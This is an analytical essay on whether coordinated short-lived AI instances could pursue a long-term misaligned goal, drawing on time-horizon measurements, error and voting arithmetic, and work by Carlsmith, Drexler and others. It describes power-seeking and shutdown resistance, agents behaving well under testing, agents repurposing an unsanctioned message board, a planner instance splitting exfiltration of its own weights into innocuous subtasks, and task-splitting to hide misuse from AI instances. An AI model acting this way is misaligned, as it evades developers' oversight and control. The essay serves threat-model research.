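# Can many short-lived AI instances together pursue a long-term goal?

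## The long-term goal argument and the many-instances reply

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions toward a goal instead of giving a single answer. Training may leave it with goals other than the ones its developers want. A misaligned goal is one that the system's developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns such goals, and part of it depends on how long a system can keep pursuing the same goal.

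The long-term goal argument is that the worst danger from misaligned AI is still some way off, because a misaligned goal does enormous harm only if a system can pursue it for months or years, and present systems lose their way on long tasks. The many-instances reply is that the danger could arise without any single long-lived system. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, which has its own working text and ends separately from other copies. A developer can start thousands of instances, at the same time or one after another. If they coordinate, they might together pursue for years a goal that each could follow only for hours or days, much as firms and armies outlast their members.

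### The argument, step by step

1. A misaligned goal threatens catastrophe when a system can plan and act on it over a long span of time.
2. Single AI systems lose coherence on long tasks. That is, at some point they drift from the goal, contradict themselves or lose track of what they have done.
3. The danger therefore waits until the coherence of a single system has grown to match such a span.

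Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the reasoning behind step 1 but does not draw the conclusion in step 3. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks when a misaligned system would have reason to seek power over people, and he names three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the game. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more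 computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

Power helps with almost any objective. If a capable planner recognizes this and has an objective that people would want to correct, it has reason to gain power and to resist the correction.

The three properties don't include duration, and Carlsmith says explicitly that he does not assume long-term objectives. He later considers whether developers could make systems safer by giving them only short-term ("myopic") objectives, and thinks this might well help. A system with a long-term objective has more time to acquire power that nobody offered it, and more reason to accept a temporary disadvantage, such as behaving well under testing so that its developers will deploy it. But he adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time. So step 1 is a matter of degree, and anyone who takes it from Carlsmith should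 include this qualification.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by the length of their goals. A short-term goal yields a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal has a horizon comparable to that of taking over the world, and it needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that humans will lose control only if two hypotheses are true: that there will be powerful AI with long-term goals, and that in several key domains only AI with long-term goals will be powerful. They accept the first for the sake of argument but doubt the second.

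They mainly argue that the world is close to chaotic, so past some point more intelligence adds little foresight. An AI engineer would therefore beat a human engineer by a wide margin, while an AI chief executive would have a small edge over a human one, if any. Their second argument is about training. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for outcomes, and if each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, a sequence of H steps reaches its reward with probability (1 − p)^H. With p at 1 percent, that is about 37 percent over 100 steps and roughly 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 steps. This argument has held up less well than the first. Reinforcement learning has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting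 by MIT Technology Review. It remains hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and in long-term strategy success is clearly both.

Barak and Edelman conclude that people should put more effort into powerful systems restricted to short horizons. Such machines, they write, "cannot by design have any long-term goals". The many-instances reply is that a thousand of these machines working together might have a long-term goal even if none of them has one individually.

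### What the reply rejects

Suppose a firm wins a contract to build a tunnel and operate it for thirty years, and no employee stays longer than ten. The firm still pursues the goal for all thirty years, although no single employee does, with the help of its contracts, drawings and accounts, and by training new people before the old ones leave.

Someone who makes the many-instances reply can accept steps 1 and 2, and can agree that each employee's part in the tunnel was short. They reject only the inference to step 3, from "no single system stays coherent for long" to "nothing made of such systems does". It goes from a claim about the parts to a claim about the whole, and the firm is a counterexample.

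The tunnel firm shows that the inference can fail, but not that AI instances can do what the firm does. The differences between the two are large. An employee who stays ten years is there for a third of the firm's project. If one AI instance could do about a week of human work, thirty years of one person's work would take some 1,500 instances in sequence, and something could be lost at each handoff. Employees also overlap with their successors for months and can call their predecessors.

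Both of the works behind the argument already contain ideas that support the reply. Carlsmith explicitly leaves open that a planning agent could consist of many interacting systems that do not themselves plan. He gives a toy example of an automated chief executive made up of several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, a second generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks for further systems. None of the four needs to be trying to maximise earnings within the law, but together they plan to do so. Carlsmith stresses that somebody designed this combination to plan. He also sees a safety advantage in the modular design, because people can perform some of the sub-tasks themselves, including oversight, although he expects pressure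 to replace slow humans as the systems around them speed up.

Barak and Edelman point to cellular automata, grids of very simple cells in which each cell reacts only to its neighbours. With enough cells, such a grid can simulate any computer, so its limits depend on the resources of the whole grid rather than the complexity of one cell. They say much the same of humans since the invention of language. This shows little more than that many instances could pursue a long-term goal together. A grid simulates a computer only if someone sets the cells up correctly, and nothing in the theorem implies that instances of a language model would fall into a useful arrangement. The reply also does not resolve their worry about chaos, because if nobody can forecast the world ten years out, a thousand instances cannot either. But together the instances could persist, which is useful even without foresight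 because they could still react to events as they happen.

### Instances, runs and what passes between them

A company that wants to move a large accounting program from an old programming language to a new one might start an instance of a model and give it one part of the program to translate. The instance's work on that assignment, from start to shutdown, is called a run. During the run, the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, including its instructions, the code it has read, its own reasoning, and the results of its commands. This limit is called the context window. When the text exceeds it, typically either the surrounding software drops the oldest part or the model writes a summary to replace it. When the run ends, the working text is lost unless somebody has saved it. An instance started from the same model the next morning has the same abilities but no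 memory of the day before.

Anything that must outlast a run therefore has to be stored outside it. A shared record is any store outside the instances that later instances can read, such as a folder of notes, a code repository or a message board. A handoff is the passing of work, findings or instructions from one instance to a later one. In the accounting example, the first instance might leave a translated file and a note that the tax tables in the original are wrong. An orchestrator, which can be a person, an ordinary program or another instance, divides the work and assigns the pieces. A checker, which may be a test, a program or an instance, accepts or rejects a finished piece. Checkers matter more here than in a human office because instances of one model share the same weights (the numbers that training fixed) and so are liable to make the same mistake, called a correlated error.

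A collective is a set of instances that act in coordination. A designer may coordinate them, or they may coordinate themselves. For example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned an unsanctioned message board into their shared record.

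### How long a task one system can manage

Step 2 needs a number, and the best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six attempts at each. For most of the tasks it has paid skilled people to do the same work as fast as they could. It then fits a curve of the form

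p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon.

METR says the horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours, not how long a model can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

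In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, but warned that its test tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements that include far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are the newest but second-hand, so they are best read as an order of magnitude.

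There are other reasons not to rely on the exact value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

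The larger doubt is whether tidy tasks resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside the AI companies to argue that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of these figures. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks, without human help, rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. Taken at face value, these figures put the 50 percent horizon for this kind of work at only a few hours in October, while on METR's tasks it had reached days.

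None of these numbers measures coherence directly. A model can fail a long task because it lost track of what it was doing, or because the task included something it couldn't do even in a short task. METR's own results suggest that the second cause matters a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a steady risk of losing track were the only cause of failure, tasks of similar length should have had similar success rates. Success also varied with the kind of work at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Step 2 is probably true, then, but the evidence for it mostly shows that long tasks are hard. This matters for the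 reply because a fresh instance may help when a model has lost track of the task, but will not help when the model lacks a necessary skill.

Even if the reply failed, it is also unclear how long the reassurance in step 3 would last. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from one working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about twenty months. If Naam is right about real work, this growth will take much longer, and the period in which only a collective could pursue a long-term goal will be longer too.

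### Four tests of long-term pursuit

A large amount of work can consist of many short tasks rather than one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one without communicating. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

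A collective pursues a goal over the long term if it keeps one goal throughout, builds on earlier work, replans after failure, and continues when new members replace old ones. The tunnel firm passes all four tests. The instances solving the thousand problems pass only the last, and only trivially, because a newcomer has nothing to continue. They fail the first because each problem is a separate goal, and "finish the list" doesn't help any instance choose a method. They fail the second because the answer to problem 412 is of no use for problem 413. They fail the third because a wrong answer lowers the total by one and changes nothing else, so there is no plan to revise. Running a million instances on such a list for a year would therefore give a company no evidence that they could pursue a goal for a year.

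The accounting program falls between the two. If its parts are independent, translating them is much like working through a list. If the tenth part won't work because of a choice made in the second, some instance has to discover this from the shared record, reopen the earlier decision and get the others to follow. The collective then either passes the tests or visibly fails them.

The many-instances reply depends first on whether instances that are each coherent only briefly can pass the four tests together, or whether errors build up in the handoffs faster than checkers remove them. If the instances can pass, the next question is whether they must share the misaligned goal. In Carlsmith's automated company, no part aims at what the whole aims at. If harmful goals can arise that way, developers could examine every instance, find nothing wrong, and still have a dangerous collective. If the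 instances do have to share the goal, aligning each of them protects against a misaligned collective. The last question is whether people would have warning. The ability might come gradually, with clumsy and short-lived attempts that people could notice and study, or suddenly, once instances became just reliable enough for their work to accumulate.

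## The arithmetic of splitting a long task among short runs

Whether errors build up across handoffs faster than checkers remove them is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the simplest model to start from comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looked at METR's results on 170 tasks and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard: the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

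S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50 percent time horizon. An agent like this has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, except that the clock counts the time a person would need and not the time the agent takes.

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks that all have to go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

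If a task needs 100 hours of human work and a model has a T50 of 10 hours, one run succeeds with probability 2^(−10), about 0.1 percent. If a hundred instances instead do an hour's worth each and hand over to the next, each has a 93.3 percent chance of getting its piece right. All hundred have to be right, so the chance of completing the task is 0.933^100, which is again about 0.1 percent. On Ord's model, splitting the task doesn't change the chance of success, because only the total length matters. This calculation slightly overstates the hundred instances' chances, since it assumes that they lose nothing in ninety-nine handoffs.

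### Adding a checker

A perfect checker accepts every good piece and rejects every bad one, and a fresh instance redoes each rejected piece. Each piece then takes an average of 1/0.933, or about 1.07, attempts, so the whole task takes about 107. Adding about seven hours' worth of work raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to certainty.

Real checkers let some bad work through. Let q be the chance that an attempt is good, and f the share of bad attempts that the checker passes. Among the pieces it accepts, the good ones make up a fraction q/(q + f(1 − q)), so a task of n pieces succeeds with probability

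(1 + f(1 − q)/q)^(−n)

The 100-hour task succeeds about 49 percent of the time with a checker that passes 10 percent of bad pieces, and about 93 percent of the time with one that passes 1 percent. The task is split the same way in both cases and in the case with no checker, so the improvement comes from the checking rather than the splitting.

Splitting a task makes a given checker much more useful. Suppose one instance attempts the whole 100 hours and the 1 percent checker looks only at the finished product. Good attempts are so rare that the bad ones the checker accepts outnumber them ten to one, and only about 9 percent of accepted products are good. Even a perfect checker would need about a thousand attempts of 100 hours each to find a good one.

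A longer task also needs a better checker. Over 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the 1 percent checker gives a success rate of only 24 percent. To keep the success rate steady on a task ten times as long, the checker has to miss bad pieces a tenth as often. This matters for the many-instances reply, which is about goals that take years. However, the formula is too pessimistic in assuming that accepting one bad piece ruins the task. In a real project, somebody may find the fault later and reopen the piece. A collective that can replan will therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, though it will have to redo whatever it has built on the fault.

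Ordinary checkers can let many wrong answers through. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied unit tests, the short programs that software engineers write to check pieces of code. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, and ran the solutions that passed its standard tests against a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the standard tests. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. When the researchers added a penalty for accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

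The models in that study are old, but the reason for the result is general. Hard pieces need many attempts, and every attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If a run gets a piece right only 1 percent of the time, and the checker passes 1 percent of bad attempts, about half of what it accepts for that piece is wrong. One such piece among the hundred would cut the whole task's success rate from 93 to about 47 percent.

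### If the hazard is not constant

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. He now thinks a curve with one more parameter describes the data better:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^a)

When a is 1, this is the old model, and when a is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of a were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With the AI value of a, a single run at the 100-hour task would succeed about 6 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. A worker with the same T50 but the human value of a would succeed about 20 percent of the time.

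If the curve describes what happens inside a task, a collective is at a disadvantage, because each new instance starts again in the risky early stretch and stops before it reaches the safer part.

| The 100-hour task, T50 of 10 hours | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (a = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 pieces, no checker | 0.1% | about 3 in 100 million |
| 100 pieces, checker passes 10% of bad work | 49% | 15% |
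| 100 pieces, checker passes 1% of bad work | 93% | 83% |
| 100 pieces, perfect checker | 107 attempts | 119 attempts |

It is doubtful that the curve describes this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve could arise if the hazard were constant within every task but some tasks were riskier per hour than others. The long tasks that agents complete would then mostly be the easy ones, so the average hazard would seem to fall even though it was constant within each task. (Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.) Zhao tests for a falling hazard using repeated runs of the same task. On METR's older data, the test counts against a falling hazard for five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. On the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The right-hand column of the table is therefore best read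 as a pessimistic case. Even in that case, a good checker brings the success rate above 80 percent.

The repeated runs also show that retries are not independent. An AI that has failed at a piece once is more likely to fail at it again than the average failure rate suggests. According to Zhao, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen therefore allow for correlation between runs of the same AI on the same task in their statistical model.

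In the extreme case, the model always succeeds at 93.3 percent of one-hour pieces and always fails at the rest. Its average success rate is the same as before, but a perfect checker now typically rejects the same six or seven pieces of a 100-piece task on every attempt. The chance that the task contains no piece the model can't do is 0.1 percent, and retrying does not improve it. Real failures fall somewhere between this case and full independence. To finish the pieces that keep failing, the collective needs a different division of the work, a stronger model or a new plan, although the checker does at least identify those pieces.

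### A million steps without an error

The best-known demonstration that short runs can add up to a very long piece of work is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models working alone usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

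Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move, so each instance existed for one step. It received the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the next instance started from there.

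Two safeguards dealt with errors. Several instances answered each step independently, and the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. The system also discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because a confused model tends to write long replies. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

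The researchers first tested a range of models on a sample of steps to estimate the cost of the full run with each. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors per step as more advanced reasoning models, and Cognizant (2025), the company whose AI lab led the work, reports that the small models gave the most reliability per dollar. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They set k to 3, so the run needed at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

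A short argument shows why a lead of three votes was enough. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It is less probable than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, because the original contained exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. As this is true of every such sequence, the odds of a wrong decision against a right one are ((1 − p)/p)^k to 1. A single step therefore succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and all s steps succeed with probability

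(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose each vote is correct with probability p = 0.998, which makes the error rate a little worse than that of the shorter replies. With one vote per step, a million-step task has no realistic chance of success. With k = 2 the whole task succeeds about 1.5 percent of the time, and with k = 3 about 99 percent of the time. Jumps like this are one reason to ask whether a collective's abilities might appear suddenly. The k needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

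Voting here does the job of the checker without anyone knowing the right answer. Unlike an ordinary checker, it depends on splitting the task, because it needs matching answers. Two instances that each make one move can easily give the same answer. If each had to produce 5,000 moves in a row at p = 0.998, a reply would be entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts, and almost no two replies would match.

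### What the puzzle made easy

The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the instances only had to apply a rule to a position. A programmer could write the same rule in a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they were testing the execution of a plan, not the insight needed to make one. In a smaller experiment, they also had instances propose and vote on ways to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95 percent of six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to divide multiplication into parts, and they say that how to find the right division of an unfamiliar task is still an open question.

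The answers could also be compared, because each step has one right move and two instances that find it write the same thing. Two good database designs or market-entry plans will hardly ever be identical. Another model could judge whether they amount to the same thing, as the study suggests, but the vote can then be no more reliable than that model's judgment.

The system passes three of the four tests of long-term pursuit. It keeps one goal because the prompt repeats the goal to every instance. It builds on earlier work because each position comes from the last, and it survives a complete change of members more than a million times. But it can't replan. An instance sees only the current position and the last move, so it can't notice that an earlier instance went wrong. *LEAD*, a 2026 study of long reasoning that includes the same one-step design among its methods, says that discarding the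 history stops errors from accumulating in the context. Discarding it also removes the evidence of past mistakes. An engineer in the tunnel firm who finds water where the survey showed rock can go back to the survey, but an instance has no earlier record to check.

The errors in the puzzle were also close to independent, as the voting formula requires. The researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence, because at an error rate of 0.2 percent each run makes about 20 errors. Even if each error had a one in ten chance of recurring, the second run would repeat none of them about one time in eight. The full run provided better evidence. When the researchers counted over-long and badly formatted replies as errors too, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence predicts. Discarding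 those replies removed only some of the excess.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the third peg's eleven disks from bottom to top, starting with disk 14 and ending with disk 2. In both wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, but it wrote the resulting position differently in each, which split the votes for this mistake between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing in extra votes that the researchers drew afterwards. Still, many instances misread the same list in the same way, even though the instructions left nothing to interpret and the model was right about 99.9 percent of the time on this task.

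### Correlated error

Voting helps only where the right answer is the most likely one. If each vote at some step has a 60 percent chance of going to the same wrong answer, raising k from 3 to 10 increases that answer's chance of winning from about 77 percent to about 98 percent. The task succeeds only if every step is right, so one such step among a million limits the success rate to about 23 percent at k = 3, however reliable the other steps are.

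There is good evidence that language models share mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models in pairs, using the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those questions, although neither company had publicly stated any link between the two models. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. So better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that voting can't correct.

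*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) benchmarks models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model at 90.5, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. The comparison with the best model is a bit unfair, because a vote that includes weak models can score below a strong model even when errors are independent. Some agreement on wrong answers is also inevitable when a question offers only a few options. But 87 percent is high, and instances of a single model would probably agree on wrong answers even more often, because they share all their weights.

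Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, or mixing different models. Rewording should help when an error comes from how the step happened to be presented, as at step 10,241, but it won't help when the model has learned something false. For that, the collective needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment, such as running the code or measuring the result, and how often that check misses errors then matters again.

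### What voting leaves behind

If voting removes the mistakes that differ between instances and keeps those they share, it may do the same with goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a way of thinking about this. They ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular, and they divide a model's error accordingly:

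error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, as when it always chooses the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes between runs. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. This is narrower than losing track of a goal, since a model can be incoherent in their sense and still hardly ever be wrong.

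The paper's experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, in most cases with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The paper concludes that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

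This supports the long-term goal argument, but only for single runs. The same paper also reports an experiment on combining runs. It took 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If a single run's error is 80 parts variance and 20 parts squared bias, averaging 16 runs leaves 5 parts variance and the same 20 parts squared bias. The total error falls to a quarter of what it was, and four fifths of the remainder is systematic. A collective could therefore be much more consistent than any of its members and still keep any tendency they share that their developers didn't intend.

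With voting, the effect depends on how common the lean is. A choice that 60 percent of instances favor wins nearly every vote when k is large, and one that 40 percent favor almost never wins. Voting would therefore mostly remove a misaligned tendency that appears in a minority of runs, which is a safety benefit, but it would make a tendency that appears in most runs show up more consistently than it did in any single instance.

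Hägele and colleagues think averaging is impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't reset the world and try again. This is a fair objection to averaging over whole runs, but in the Hanoi experiment the instances voted on proposed moves before the system made one. A collective could vote this way on many ordinary decisions, such as whether to send a message or which file to change, but not when the options become clear only after someone has acted. Hägele and colleagues also expect some other ways of removing random error to have the same effect as averaging. Whether teams of agents do better than single ones is a separate, empirical question.

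The larger problem is that a bias need not be a goal. A model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong isn't trying to achieve anything. To work as a misaligned goal, a shared bias would have to push many different decisions in the same direction, and the GPQA experiment doesn't show that. The paper raises a concern about training. If developers reward the wrong thing, the difference between what the model does and what they wanted is a bias, and it could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

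A separate checker would catch such a tendency only if it tested for it. A test suite that checks only whether the code runs will pass code that runs but also gives the system more access than it needs. Meyerson and colleagues see a safety advantage in extreme splitting, because each instance sees very little and several independent instances on every step would find it hard to collude. That should help against one instance that behaves differently from the rest. It protects much less against a tendency all the copies share, because they can cast the same vote without communicating.

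## Whose goal a collective pursues: the theoretical positions

A collective can pursue a harmful goal because all the copies share a tendency toward it, but the goal could also belong to a person who gives the orders or to one instance that plans for the rest. It could be written in a document that each new instance follows, or no one might hold it, as in Carlsmith's automated company. The instances have to share the goal only if it comes from their common weights. In the other cases, most of them could have no objectionable goal.

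| Where the goal sits | Must the instances share it? | What has to last | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a person | No | The person's intention | Instances that see the purpose and refuse |
| With one planning instance | No, only the planner has it | The planner's grasp of the goal and of progress | A planner that loses track, or workers that refuse |
| In the shared weights | Yes | The model, and what its prompts bring out | Goals that concern only the instance's own run, or a new model |
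| In a written plan | No, but they must follow it | The text, and the habit of obeying it | Bad edits, or newcomers that reject the plan |
| With nobody | No | The incentives | A change in the incentives |

### A person or a planner holds the goal

A person who directs a collective supplies the coherence that single AI systems lack. People can hold a goal for decades, and they can divide it into short tasks for AI instances without revealing the overall goal, as the operators of an espionage campaign did in 2025 with instances of Anthropic's Claude. An instance asked to write a password-testing program, for example, may mistake its user for a security engineer.

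If the person wants the harm, the goal isn't misaligned in the sense defined earlier, because a user intended it. This is usually called misuse, and training instances to serve their users more faithfully would make it worse. An instance can stop it by recognising what its piece of the task is for and refusing. The person can respond by splitting the task into smaller pieces, but instances that know less about the whole produce pieces that fit together less well, so the person has more work to do to combine them.

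If an AI instance does the planning instead of a person, the goal can be misaligned in the full sense, even if the workers don't share it. A planner that wanted to keep a copy of its own weights outside the company could ask one worker to rent storage, another to write a backup script and a third to schedule it, all ordinary tasks.

This may seem only to move the coherence problem to the planner. If single instances lose coherence on long tasks, a planner that runs for a year will too, and the collective will fail as a single system would.

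The planner does have to stay coherent, but over much less work. Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of skilled human work, and the planner reads a report and decides what to do next after every 20 hours of it. If each of these hundred decisions would take a skilled person ten minutes, the planning comes to about 17 hours. On Ord's constant-hazard model, a planner needs a time horizon of about 110 hours to finish the planning with 90 percent probability, while a single instance doing the whole project would need about 13,000 hours.

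Those figures hold only if planning is under 1 percent of the work, and in some projects it's far more. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system. When that goes badly, whoever plans the next step has to understand most of what the workers tried. An hour of planning may also be harder to get right than an hour of coding. A test can expose a faulty function within minutes, while a poor strategy may look fine for months, so the checkers that catch the workers' mistakes often can't catch the planner's. The objection is therefore partly right. A planner reduces the coherence that a long project requires, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, but the planning itself still requires coherence and is the hardest part to check.

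The planning can be split across several runs, though. A new planner could start each week from a record of the goal, the decisions so far and the reasons for them. The goal would then be kept in the record, and no instance would have to hold it for longer than a week.

A collective with a single planner is easier for developers to check, because they can read everything the planner writes and compare its instructions with the assignment. But if the planner and the workers are copies of one model, whatever gave the planner its goal may have affected the workers too.

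### Drexler's case that nobody needs a long-term planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even very advanced AI does not require a unified agent with long-term goals. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, each system performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, and together the systems can do anything people want done, including developing new services. His example is a machine translation system, which may need to know a great deal about the world but has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given.

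Drexler's argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people who worry about AI usually accept. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, Drexler points out, a superintelligent system can have a goal that ends with its task. The standard reasons for a system to preserve itself and gather resources apply to goals about the indefinite future. In a system with a bounded task, these efforts are wasted, and developers who optimise it for speed and cost will tend to remove them.

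Somebody still has to coordinate the services, but Drexler argues that coordination also consists of bounded tasks, each of which has an end. He lists consulting users about what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality and upgrading them.

He also rejects the idea that a system made of rational agents must itself be a rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the members' preferences, and the members can compete or criticise each other's proposals. A user can ask one service for a plan and a competing service to find its flaws, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent.

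Drexler's argument is about what people need to build, and he concedes that somebody could still combine services into a unified agent, since services can do anything. He also thinks agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, since evolution produced powerful agents from simpler parts, and he calls this possibility a real concern.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. But he questions how separate services would work together on a task such as writing his reply. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while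 another wrote the essay.

Ngo then argues that the coordinator needs a broad understanding of the world to combine services to do new and complicated things. It may also need very long training episodes, because it has to carry out a plan and observe the results. Such a system begins to look like the long-term planner that the services were supposed to replace, and it can use all the other services. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the coordinator into bounded services too. In that case, he says, their real disagreement is about how well the split version would compete with a unified one.

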